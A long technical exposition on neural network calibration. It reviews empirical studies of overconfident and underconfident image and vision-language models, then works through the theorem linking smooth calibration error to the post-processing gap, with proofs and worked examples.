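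Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on undistorted images gave a low ECE on similar images, but the ECE rose considerably under stronger distortion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. To check whether averaging helped only because of the networks' total size, they doubled the number of filters in single networks, but this did not help under medium or strong distortion. They also showed non-digit images to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still produced highly confident answers.

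### More accurate and better calibrated in 2021

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be more overconfident. Before this, it had seemed that networks would keep getting more overconfident as they became more accurate.

Several of the families were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image and so combine neighbouring pixels first. Among these, BiT is a ResNet pretrained on large labelled collections, and SimCLR is a ResNet pretrained without labels. Two newer families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, cut the image into patches instead of using convolution. ViT combines the patches using attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other, while MLP-Mixer uses simpler layers. The comparison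 also included AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and CLIP, which learns to match images with text.

ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were all accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. One ViT had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, and a larger one had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. The two ImageNet networks from 2017 had an ECE of about 0.06. The number of bins is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Minderer and colleagues used 100, which would tend to raise the ECE.

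As the two ViTs suggest, larger models within a family were usually more accurate but slightly less well calibrated, at least after temperature scaling had removed general over- or underconfidence. This is a weak form of the 2017 trend. The differences between families were more striking. At any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiTs, so changing a BiT's size could not make it as well calibrated as an equally accurate ViT.

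Minderer and colleagues also showed that such comparisons can easily mislead. Among BiT models, after temperature scaling, ECE varied almost linearly with error rate, but whether it rose or fell as error increased depended on the number of bins. Chance adds more to the binned ECE of a less accurate model, and this effect grows with the number of bins. They therefore looked at accuracy and calibration together, and checked that log loss and the Brier score gave similar comparisons between families.

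For many users, the small differences in calibration would not matter much. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can either accept a model's answer or set it aside for a fixed penalty, as when a doctor reviews a difficult scan. They compared two BiT models, one 8 percentage points more accurate and the other with an ECE lower by 0.009. The more accurate model led to a lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of the answers.

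Distorted images still made both accuracy and calibration worse, but calibration worsened more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but generally better calibrated under strong distortion. The families that did best on ImageNet also did best on other collections, including drawings and sculptures of the same objects.

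### Underconfident classifiers

Some later classifiers are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. An older ViT was right less often, 81.8% of the time, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the ViT.

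The ECE of the newer models fell as Hekler and colleagues distorted the images more. Suppose, for example, that a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. If distortion lowers its accuracy to 76% and its confidence to 74%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, although confidence fell much less than accuracy.

Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in one underconfident family, and warned that such models are merely adjusted to a particular amount of distortion. After temperature scaling, that family's ECE rose with distortion, as it did for the other models. Hekler and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on ordinary images raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 at the strongest distortion. The newer models still seem to have some real advantage. Their confidence drifted less relative to their accuracy, and after correction their ECE stayed below that of the older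 models even on very different images.

### Vision-language models

CLIP can classify images without training on the task's labels, by comparing each image with the names of the classes. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy. But in *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) examined 326 image models and found that vision-language models, the type CLIP belongs to, had an average calibration error more than seven times that of comparable standard classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* cites earlier work in which CLIP's calibration depended on the images and captions used to train it.

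Adapting CLIP to a task can also worsen its calibration. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.050 for one version of CLIP on four variants of ImageNet. A method that adjusts the model during testing raised its average accuracy from 57% to 63%, but raised the ECE to 0.285. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), learning a better text prompt from labelled examples leaves CLIP underconfident on the classes in those examples and overconfident on new ones.

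Newer vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, and their calibration varies widely. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), the ECE of four models on one difficult set of questions ranged from 0.168 to 0.581 when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning usually made their answer probabilities less calibrated, and on a set of mathematical questions it raised one model's ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. However, it made agreement among repeated attempts a better guide to accuracy.

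The confidence a model states when asked can also be poorly calibrated. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.432 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.402 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Further training aimed at calibration reduced these to 0.116 and 0.081. These figures can't be compared directly with those for ImageNet because the questions are different and often much harder.

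### Architecture, training recipe or data

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explained much of the difference in calibration between model families, mainly because they had ruled out model size and the amount of pretraining data. One BiT design pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had an ECE after temperature scaling of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The two best-calibrated families did not use convolution, so the researchers speculated that its built-in preference for local patterns might harm calibration.

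This explanation soon ran into trouble. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, added ConvNeXt and another transformer, Swin, to the comparison. Their results cover ordinary ImageNet and ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fooled a ResNet:

| Family | Type | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
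| ViT | Transformer | 0.014–0.018 | 0.120–0.229 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.055–0.084 | 0.062–0.088 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.023–0.029 | 0.075–0.083 |
| BiT | Convolutional | 0.035–0.094 | 0.299–0.429 |

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers are consistently better calibrated. Hesse and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between the two types at similar sizes, while Hekler and colleagues found convolutional networks better calibrated on four sets of medical images.

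The evidence on training data also conflicts. Hesse and colleagues found that models trained on a larger version of ImageNet had little more than half the calibration error of those trained on the standard version, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Minderer and colleagues may have missed such an effect because they varied the data only for BiT and because temperature scaling removes any change in overall confidence.

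The training recipe also affects calibration, but not always in the same direction. Longer pretraining made BiT slightly less calibrated, whereas Hesse and colleagues found lower calibration error in models trained for 300 or 600 passes with newer recipes. Hekler and colleagues found that all their models, once trained further on skin images, became less calibrated as distortion increased. They took this as a sign that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training, especially pretraining on many similar images, rather than from the architectures.

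Measured calibration differs between studies even for models of the same design and size. For the base-size ConvNeXt, Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.029 and Hekler and colleagues reported 0.094, although both groups took their models from the same software library. The difference could come from the version of the weights or from how the images were prepared. When Pinto and colleagues changed how they prepared the images, the ECE of one BiT model fell from 0.051 to 0.012.

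Published models usually differ in architecture, data and training method, so comparing them cannot show which of these causes differences in calibration. Hekler and colleagues wrote that finding the cause would take large training runs that vary these factors systematically, which they did not attempt. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) approaches the conflict between the 2017 and 2021 findings by separating a network's calibration on its training data from how much that calibration worsens on new data.

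## The theorem: calibration means no simple correction would lower the loss

Image classifiers trained to minimize log loss have sometimes been well calibrated and sometimes badly overconfident, so training with a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues showed that a predictor, whatever its architecture, is close to calibrated if and only if no slowly varying post-processing would lower its expected loss by much. Post-processing here means replacing each prediction with a fixed function of that prediction.

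### The exact version

Let κ stand for a post-processing function. For every strictly proper loss ℓ, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if

E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))] for every κ.

We prove this separately for each group of cases with the same prediction v. Suppose first that f is calibrated, so the event happens in a fraction v of the group's cases. Because the loss is proper, no other single prediction for the whole group has a lower expected loss than v, so replacing v with κ(v) cannot lower the expected loss. Averaging over the groups gives the inequality.

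Now suppose that f is not calibrated. Let κ(v) be E[y | f(x) = v], the frequency of the event in the group of cases where f predicts v. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing v with κ(v) lowers the expected loss in every group where the two differ and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The groups where they differ make up a positive share of the cases, so the overall loss falls and the inequality fails.

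Only the second half of the proof requires the loss to be strictly proper. Under the zero-one score, for example, no relabelling improves a model that always predicts 0.7 when the true rate is 0.6, even though the model is miscalibrated. The first half holds for any proper loss. If no post-processing can lower a network's log loss, the network is calibrated, so none can lower its squared loss or any other proper loss either.

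Foster and Vohra proved the result for squared loss in 1998. They considered only corrections that change a single prediction value. These are enough because each group contributes separately to the loss and any relabelling is a combination of such changes. Gopalan and colleagues note that half of the argument, which shows that no correction helps a calibrated predictor, extends easily to all proper losses.

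We can also calculate how much an unrestricted post-processing would save. For squared loss, the saving is E(f − E[y | f])², the calibration term from the split of the loss. Gopalan and Hu give the general formula. Let φ(v) be minus the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve when the true probability is v. This function is convex for every proper loss. In a group with prediction v and true frequency c, the saving is

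φ(c) − φ(v) − φ′(v)·(c − v),

which is the height of φ at c above the tangent line drawn at v. Mathematicians call it a Bregman divergence. For squared loss, φ(v) = v² − v and the formula reduces to (c − v)².

### Corrections that change slowly

The exact version has the same flaw as ECE. In the two-input example, unrestricted post-processing can map the predictions 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε to their correct labels, 1 and 0, which removes the entire squared loss of (1/2 + ε)². If both predictions are exactly 1/2, no post-processing reduces the loss. An arbitrarily small change in the predictor can therefore change the possible reduction from more than 1/4 to 0.

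The exact version also asks too much of a network. Błasiok and colleagues point out that we should not expect a network to represent every function that jumps between neighbouring predictions. They therefore allow only corrections of the form

κ(v) = v + η(v),

where the update η is 1-Lipschitz, like the weights in the smooth calibration error, smCE, and κ(v) stays between 0 and 1. If s is smaller than t, it follows that

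0 ≤ κ(t) − κ(s) ≤ 2(t − s).

An allowed correction can thus shift predictions, merge them, or move them up to twice as far apart, but it cannot reverse their order.

The post-processing gap is the most that such a correction could save:

gap(f) = E(y − f(x))² − min over allowed κ of E(y − κ(f(x)))².

The main theorem ties this gap to smCE, the largest average of w(f(x))·(y − f(x)) over 1-Lipschitz weights w between −1 and 1. For every predictor and every distribution,

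smCE(f)² ≤ gap(f) ≤ 2·smCE(f).

So a small gap guarantees a small smCE, and a small smCE guarantees a small gap.

### The proof

Take any allowed correction with update η and expand the square:

E(y − f − η(f))² = E(y − f)² − 2·E[η(f)(y − f)] + E[η(f)²].

The correction therefore saves

2·E[η(f)(y − f)] − E[η(f)²].

Both inequalities follow from this expression.

The upper bound holds because η is one of the weights in the definition of smCE. It is 1-Lipschitz, and it lies between −1 and 1 since both v and κ(v) lie between 0 and 1. Therefore E[η(f)(y − f)] is at most smCE. The subtracted term E[η(f)²] is never negative, so no allowed correction can lower the loss by more than 2·smCE.

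For the lower bound, we need a correction that saves at least smCE². Let w be any weight from the definition of smCE and let β = E[w(f)(y − f)]. Use the weight itself as the update, scaled by β:

κ(v) = v + β·w(v), cut off at 0 and 1.

Two details need checking before we compute the saving.

- The correction is allowed. Since β lies between −1 and 1, the function β·w is 1-Lipschitz. With the cut-off, the update is min(max(β·w(v), −v), 1 − v), and taking the larger or smaller of two 1-Lipschitz functions gives another 1-Lipschitz function.
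- The cut-off does not raise the loss. Every label is 0 or 1, so moving a value from below 0 up to 0, or from above 1 down to 1, never takes it further from the label.

We can therefore ignore the cut-off and still have a lower bound on the saving:

2β·E[w(f)(y − f)] − β²·E[w(f)²] = 2β² − β²·E[w(f)²] ≥ β².

The last step uses |w| ≤ 1. The gap is at least β² for every weight w, and the best weight makes β equal to smCE, so the gap is at least smCE².

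The square comes from choosing the best step size. Moving the predictions by s times the best weight lowers the loss by at least 2s·smCE − s². This bound is largest at s = smCE, where it equals smCE².

The proof assumes nothing about the distribution, so it also holds for a finite list of cases if we replace expectations with averages over the list. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses this version to study calibration on a training set.

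### Three predictors

The model that always predicts 0.7 when the true rate is 0.6 meets the lower bound exactly. Every prediction is too high by 0.1, so a constant weight of −1 gives an smCE of 0.1. The squared loss is 0.25, and lowering every prediction to 0.6 reduces it to 0.24. The gap is 0.01, which equals smCE².

In the two-input example, the best allowed correction moves both predictions to 1/2, because it cannot reverse their order. The squared loss falls from (1/2 + ε)² to 1/4, so the gap is ε + ε². The smCE is ε/2 + ε², so twice the smCE exceeds the gap by only ε².

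The table adds the overconfident predictor that says 0.9 or 0.1:

| Predictor | smCE | Lower bound, smCE² | Gap | Upper bound, 2·smCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7, true rate 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1, true rates 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.0064 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Two inputs, ε = 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.00003 | 0.0101 | 0.0102 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same gap, but their smCE differs by a factor of about 20, so the gap limits smCE but doesn't determine it.

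Błasiok and colleagues use similar examples to prove that neither constant in the theorem can be improved. For the upper bound, they swap the predictions of the two-input predictor, so that the input with label 1 gets the higher one. The best allowed correction doubles the distance between the two predictions. The gap is ε − 3ε² and the smCE is ε/2 − ε², so the ratio of the gap to the smCE approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

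The theorem can give a much tighter bound than the common argument from proper losses to calibration, which compares a predictor's loss with the lowest loss any predictor could reach. Suppose the forecaster says 0.4 every day in a place where it rains on 40% of days, and a perfect forecaster could foresee the weather with certainty. The constant forecast has a squared loss of 0.24 and the perfect one 0, so the common argument allows a typical miss of up to 0.49 between forecast and frequency. But no post-processing can improve a constant forecast that already equals the base rate, so its gap is 0 and the theorem correctly gives an smCE of 0.

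### Log loss and logits

The theorem fails if we keep the same corrections and replace squared loss with log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally likely inputs, whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The predictor outputs a tiny ε for the first and 1 − ε for the second. Each prediction is less than 0.1 away from the true probability, and the smCE stays below 0.05 however small ε is. But one label in ten is the outcome that was given probability ε, and each such label has a log loss of −ln ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

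When ε is one in a million, the expected log loss is about 1.38. Correcting the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers it by 1.06, to 0.33. When ε is one in a trillion, the same correction lowers the loss by 2.44. As ε shrinks, the reduction grows without limit while the smCE hardly changes, so no constant multiple of the smCE can bound it.

The remedy is to correct the logits instead of the probabilities. This is also where a longer network would make the correction, since designers usually insert extra layers before the final sigmoid. In terms of the logit z, log loss is

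ln(1 + e^z) − y·z.

The slope of the loss with respect to the logit z is f − y, as we saw for logistic regression. This slope lies between −1 and 1, so changing the logit by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. The slope changes at a rate of f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4.

Błasiok and colleagues define two new quantities on this scale. The dual post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected log loss from replacing each logit z by z + η(z), where η is 1-Lipschitz and lies between −4 and 4. The dual smCE is the largest average of w(z)·(y − f), where the weight w lies between −1 and 1 and satisfies |w(s) − w(t)| ≤ |s − t|/4. The theorem then becomes

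2·(dual smCE)² ≤ dual gap ≤ 4·(dual smCE).

The dual smCE is never smaller than the ordinary smCE. The sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, so any weight that changes slowly with the prediction also changes slowly enough with the logit. A small dual gap therefore guarantees ordinary smooth calibration too:

smCE ≤ √(dual gap / 2).

The proof follows the same plan as before. The function ln(1 + e^z) is convex, so it never falls below its tangent line, and an update η lowers the expected loss by at most E[η(z)(y − f)]. Dividing η by 4 gives an allowed weight, so the reduction is at most 4·(dual smCE). The function's slope changes at a rate of at most 1/4, so the function rises above its tangent by at most η²/8. If β is the average of w(z)(y − f) for an allowed weight w, the update η = 4β·w therefore lowers the expected loss by at least 4β² − 16β²/8 = 2β².

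The model that predicts 0.7 when the true rate is 0.6 has a logit of 0.85, while the correct logit is 0.41. Lowering the logit by 0.44 reduces the log loss by 0.0226. The dual smCE is 0.1, so the theorem requires a reduction between 0.02 and 0.4.

The upper bound also holds in the troublesome example with probabilities near 0 and 1. With ε equal to one in a million, the logits are about −13.8 and 13.8, and a correction can move each of them at most 4 closer to zero. This lowers the loss by 4 on the one label in ten that goes against the prediction and barely raises it on the rest, so the dual gap is about 0.40. The dual smCE is about 0.1, which makes the upper bound about 0.40 as well. With ε equal to one in a trillion, the gap and the bound barely change. The limit of 4 excludes much of the possible reduction in loss from the dual gap, but it keeps the gap in proportion to the calibration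 error.

### Other proper losses

Logits are a special case of something that every proper loss has. For a prediction v, define the dual prediction

t = ℓ(0, v) − ℓ(1, v),

which is how much more the prediction costs if the event does not happen than if it does. Błasiok and colleagues use a classical correspondence between proper losses and convex functions, which provides a convex function ψ such that

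ℓ(y, v) = ψ(t) − y·t.

When ψ is smooth, its slope at t is the original prediction v. Let λ be a limit on how fast this slope can change. If we allow 1-Lipschitz updates to t of size at most 1/λ, and weights that change with t at a rate of at most λ, the general theorem is

½·(dual smCE)² ≤ λ·(dual gap) ≤ dual smCE.

Putting in the two common losses gives the constants above:

| Loss | Dual prediction t | ψ(t) | λ | Bounds on the gap |
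|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 2v − 1 | (t + 1)²/4 | 1/2 | smCE² and 2·smCE |
| Log loss | ln(v / (1 − v)) | ln(1 + e^t) | 1/4 | 2·(dual smCE)² and 4·(dual smCE) |

For squared loss, t is the prediction on a stretched scale, so we could correct the probabilities directly. The zero-one score has no suitable λ because the slope of its ψ jumps.

Błasiok and colleagues proved this for two labels and expected it to extend to more. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to more labels, including for language models, whose outputs are sequences of words. With many possible outputs, a correction adds a number to the logarithm of each output's probability and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. For example, to lower the confidence in the top answer from 0.7 to 0.6, we subtract 0.44 from the logarithm of its probability, the same shift as for the logit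 above. A model has perfect confidence calibration if and only if no correction that adjusts the top answer according to its confidence would lower the log loss. An approximate version also holds, for other proper losses and for stronger kinds of calibration.

### How strong the guarantee is

The lower bound in the theorem gives a fairly weak guarantee because of the square. A gap of 0.01 allows an smCE of 0.1, and making the gap a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, makes the allowed smCE only ten times smaller, at 0.01. The model that always predicts 0.7 is wrong by 0.1 on every prediction, but its squared loss is only 4% above what the best correction would give, a difference that a developer could easily overlook.

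The loss and the calibration error must also refer to the same distribution. If no correction lowers the loss on the training cases, the network is calibrated on those cases, but perhaps not on new ones. Temperature scaling is a correction of the logits, so its success on the ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested was a sign that the network still had a considerable gap on new images, even if a correction could barely have lowered the loss on the training set.

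Even on a single distribution, the guarantee holds only on average over the whole population. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history. Suppose these patients make up 5% of the people given a predicted risk of 0.3, and half of them fall ill. If 28.9% of the others fall ill, the overall frequency is 30%. No function of the prediction alone can lower the loss, because it must assign all these people the same risk.

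A correction that also uses the medical history could lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such corrections, with the same constants as in the general theorem. The corresponding calibration error measures how strongly the prediction errors correlate with any chosen function of both the input and the prediction. If the chosen functions pick out groups of people, a small calibration error means the predictions are multicalibrated, or calibrated within each group as well as overall.

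### Decisions at a threshold

If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, no post-processing of its predictions can lower any proper loss. A small smCE does not guarantee this, as the two-input predictor showed for someone who acts when the prediction is at least 1/2. A proper form of the zero-one loss counts this person's mistakes, and replacing each prediction p with 1 − p lowers that loss from 1 to 0, however small the smCE is.

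This does not contradict the theorem, because the replacement reverses the order of the predictions and so is not an allowed correction. The choice of loss also matters, since with ε = 0.01 the same reversal lowers the squared loss only from 0.2601 to 0.2401.

Breaking losses into simpler ones explains the difference. Gopalan and colleagues use the fact that every bounded proper loss is, apart from terms that do not depend on the prediction, a weighted sum of losses that each depend on the prediction only through whether it is above or below one threshold. Squared loss spreads its weight evenly over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The two-input predictor causes trouble only at thresholds between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε, a small fraction of that range. The zero-one loss puts all its weight on the threshold at 1/2, which is inside that interval.

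Gopalan and Hu prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, the calibration decision loss is at least ECE² and at most 2·ECE, so a small ECE guarantees a small calibration decision loss. In the two-input example, the ECE is above 1/2, so the large gain we saw is within the upper bound.

### A small gap is not a zero gradient

Training usually follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters lower the loss fastest, and it can stop where the gradient is zero. Błasiok and colleagues stress that their condition instead concerns changes to the predictions. A network may be unable to make those changes by adjusting its parameters.

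We can see this in a model with one parameter. Let the input x be 1 or −1 equally often, and let the event happen 80% of the time when x = 1 and 50% of the time when x = −1. The model computes the logit a·x, and training chooses a to minimize log loss. The minimum is at a ≈ 0.62, where the gradient is zero and the model predicts 0.65 for x = 1 and 0.35 for x = −1. Both predictions are 0.15 too low. Adding 0.7 to every logit would change them to about 0.79 and 0.52 and lower the log loss by about 0.05, but the model has no parameter that adds a constant to the logit.

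The gap can also be zero when the gradient is not. Suppose the model has a constant b, so that the logit is b + a·x, and training starts with a = 0 and b set so that every prediction is 0.65, the base rate. The model is perfectly calibrated, and no post-processing of its predictions would lower the loss. Gradient descent would still increase a, because the input carries information that the model is not using.

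The theorem therefore does not guarantee that training will produce a calibrated network. Błasiok and colleagues have not proved that the usual training methods give real networks a small gap, and they call the connection heuristic. Even a perfect optimizer is guaranteed to remove the gap only if the model family contains the corrected versions of its own predictors, and the one-parameter family above does not.

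## Why small or limited models can be miscalibrated at their lowest loss

Training can only find the best predictor in the family it searches, and the corrected versions of that predictor may lie outside the family. To isolate this effect, we assume below that data are unlimited, so the training loss equals the expected loss. Unless stated otherwise, we also assume that training reaches the lowest loss the family allows. Any remaining miscalibration must then come from the family's limited capacity, meaning that it can represent only some functions.

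### Logistic regression on two overlapping intervals

Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one numeric input, x, and two equally common labels, y = 0 and y = 1. When y = 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1. When y = 1, x is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below x = −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above x = 1.

With one input, the logit in logistic regression is a·x + b. The example is symmetric, so the best b is 0. Since the log loss has slope f − y in the logit, the best a satisfies

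E[x · f(x)] = E[x · y] = 1/2.

The right side is 1/2 because half the cases have label 1 and x averages 1 in those cases. The left side rises from about 0.494 at a = 1.4 to about 0.506 at a = 1.5 and reaches 1/2 at a ≈ 1.45.

Near x = 1, this model predicts a probability of 0.81 for label 1, but the true probability is 0.5 just below x = 1 and 1 just above it. The true log-odds jump from minus infinity to 0 and then to plus infinity, and the model can only approximate them with a straight line.

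The same family includes the constant prediction 1/2 (a = b = 0), which is perfectly calibrated but has a log loss of 0.693. The best logistic regression has a lower log loss, 0.424, so minimizing the loss selects it even though it is miscalibrated.

The shape of the data matters more here than the amount of overlap. If we replace the two uniform distributions with normal distributions that have the same means and variances, the true log-odds are exactly 1.5·x. This is a straight line, so the best logistic regression is perfectly calibrated, even though its slope barely differs from the 1.45 above.

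Błasiok and colleagues call the miscalibration in the uniform example severe, which is fair if we measure it by ECE, which is about 0.12. The smooth calibration error, smCE, is only about 0.012, because predictions slightly below 0.81 are too high, those slightly above it are too low, and a slowly varying weight can't separate the two. The miscalibration is therefore a serious problem for someone who acts when the prediction crosses 0.8, but a small one for someone who only needs probabilities close to those of some calibrated predictor.

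A correction to the model's logit z can still lower the loss from 0.424 to 0.383. It sets z to 0 if z lies between −0.87 and 0.87, and otherwise to twice its distance beyond that range, keeping the sign. This is one of the slowly varying corrections that the main theorem allows for log loss. Logistic regression can't make this correction itself, because the corrected logit is no longer linear in x.

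### Families that contain their own corrections

A family of predictors is closed under post-processing if, whenever it contains a predictor f, it also contains every allowed correction of f. No allowed correction can improve the lowest-loss predictor in such a family, because the corrected predictor would also be in the family.

The same argument applies when training only comes close to the lowest loss. If the squared loss of f is within ε of the best in the family, the post-processing gap is at most ε, because a corrected predictor is still in the family and so can't reduce the loss by more than that. By the main theorem, smCE is then at most √ε. Unlike the bound from the common argument, this one is useful even if the family's best predictor is far from the true probabilities.

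Decision trees are closed in this sense. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and outputs the number stored at the end of the resulting path, which is called a leaf. We can apply any correction function, even one with jumps, by changing only the numbers at the leaves, so the tree stays the same size. A tree with the lowest loss for its size is therefore perfectly calibrated, even if it is tiny.

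On the two overlapping intervals, the best tree with one question asks whether x is above 1. It predicts 1 if so and 1/3 otherwise. The table compares it with the other models:

| Model | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Best tree with one question | 0.477 | 0 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression with the correction above | 0.383 | 0.05 |
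| Best tree with two questions | 0.347 | 0 |

The one-question tree can output only two different numbers and has a higher loss than logistic regression, yet it is calibrated. A low-capacity family is still calibrated at its lowest loss if, for every model in the family, it also contains the version of that model with its outputs corrected.

Logistic regression can stretch all its logits by multiplying a and b by a constant, and shift them by changing b. At its lowest loss, no further stretch or shift can reduce the loss, so correcting any remaining miscalibration requires a nonlinear change to the logits. The same holds for any network that ends in an ordinary linear layer followed by a sigmoid or softmax, as long as the weights in that layer are free to change.

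Deep networks can also bend their logits. The most common unit in such networks, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The correction above equals

2·ReLU(z − 0.87) − 2·ReLU(−z − 0.87),

so two extra units placed after the logit would carry it out. With steeper slopes and a wider flat part, the same two units could bring the loss as close as we like to 0.347, the lowest loss of any predictor.

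Depth helps because a correction takes the network's prediction as its input, and later layers can apply it after earlier layers compute the prediction. Widening a layer adds features but no later stage to apply the correction. A wide, shallow network may still be able to approximate the corrected function directly from x, but this can take many more units. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that logistic regression and support vector machines were often miscalibrated because they lack such a later stage.

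However, networks of a fixed size are not exactly closed under correction. If a network already uses all its units to compute f, it has none left for the correction. We therefore need results that account for how much a correction adds to the network's size.

### Paying for a correction

One way to do this is to let the model grow but charge for its size. Let μ(f) be any measure of a predictor's complexity, such as the number of layers, and choose the f that minimizes

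E(y − f)² + λ·μ(f),

where λ is the price of one unit of complexity. Błasiok and colleagues prove that if the family is closed under post-processing, and a correction adds at most one unit of complexity, then smCE ≤ √λ.

The proof compares f with its corrected version κ(f). Since f minimizes the total,

E(y − f)² + λ·μ(f) ≤ E(y − κ(f))² + λ·μ(κ(f)) ≤ E(y − κ(f))² + λ·μ(f) + λ.

Subtracting λ·μ(f) from both ends shows that the correction lowers the squared loss by at most λ. So the post-processing gap is at most λ, and the main theorem gives the bound on smCE.

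For example, suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per layer and one layer is enough for any allowed correction. The chosen network has an smCE of at most 0.01. If a correction takes four layers, the bound doubles to 0.02, because the gap can be as large as the total penalty for those layers.

Some common penalties violate the condition on μ. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Doubling a logistic regression's logits quadruples this penalty, so the increase has no fixed limit. A heavy penalty of this kind can keep the logits too small and leave the model underconfident.

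Błasiok and colleagues also describe a procedure without an explicit penalty. It finds the best model of some size, then the best model at a size with room for one added correction. If the larger model lowers the squared loss by more than a chosen amount α, the procedure moves up to that size and repeats. Otherwise it stops and keeps the smaller model. That model's post-processing gap is at most α, because the larger size has room for the smaller model plus any one correction. The squared loss lies between 0 and 1, so the procedure takes at most 1/α rounds, or 100 for α = 0.01.

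Engineers develop networks in a similar way, since they would probably add a layer if it clearly improved the results. But the guarantee requires finding the best model of each size, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for neural networks.

### Unlucky network sizes

People usually choose a network's size before training it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that the network with the lowest loss at a given size is close to calibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes.

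Their result covers more than ordinary calibration. It concerns tests c(x, f(x)) that take both the input and the prediction and output a number between −1 and 1. The predictor passes a test within γ if

|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ.

Tests that depend only on the prediction check ordinary calibration. A test that equals 1 for one group of people and 0 for everyone else checks the average error in that group. A predictor that passes every test in a collection is multicalibrated with respect to that collection.

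Suppose the tests are all those that a ReLU network with k nodes can compute. For any tolerance α and all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes n, every n-node network with the lowest squared loss for its size passes all the tests to within √α. At those sizes, a network whose loss is within ε of the lowest passes them to within √(α + ε).

The result is surprising because training minimizes only one loss, while earlier work had shown that a multicalibrated predictor can compete with a class of simpler models under many losses at once.

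The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose the network f fails a test c, and let β = E[c · (y − f)]. Adding β·c to the prediction, and cutting off the result at 0 and 1, lowers the squared loss by at least β². This is the same calculation as in the proof of the main theorem.
2. The corrected predictor fits in a network with n + k + 2 nodes, since it uses n nodes for f, k for the test and 2 for the cut-off. Let OPT(n) be the lowest squared loss at size n. The corrected loss cannot be below OPT(n + k + 2), so for a network with the lowest loss at size n, β² is at most OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2). If this drop is at most α, the network passes every test within √α.
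3. It remains to count the sizes at which the drop exceeds α. Sort the sizes into k + 2 sequences, each increasing in steps of k + 2. Within one sequence, the drops add up to at most 1, because the lowest loss never rises with size and always lies between 0 and 1. So at most 1/α of them can exceed α, and the k + 2 sequences together contain at most (k + 2)/α unlucky sizes.

Fifty nodes can produce a curve of 50 straight pieces, and such a curve can stay within 0.01 of any weight that smCE allows. For k = 50 and α = 0.01, there are 52 sequences with at most 100 unlucky sizes each, or at most 5,200 in total. At every other size, the best network therefore has an smCE of at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

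This is of little use for small networks, because every size up to 5,200 nodes could be unlucky. Even a one-node network can output the base rate, which has a squared loss of at most 1/4, so the drops in each sequence from size 1 onward add up to at most 1/4. That lowers the limit to about 1,300 unlucky sizes, which could still include many small networks.

The exceptions matter less for large networks. At most 0.52% of the first million sizes are exceptions, and a size penalty removes them. If training also chooses the number of nodes, n, and adds α·n/(k + 2) to the squared loss, the chosen network always passes the tests within √α. In the example, the penalty is about 0.0002 per node, and the network needs at most 5,200 nodes.

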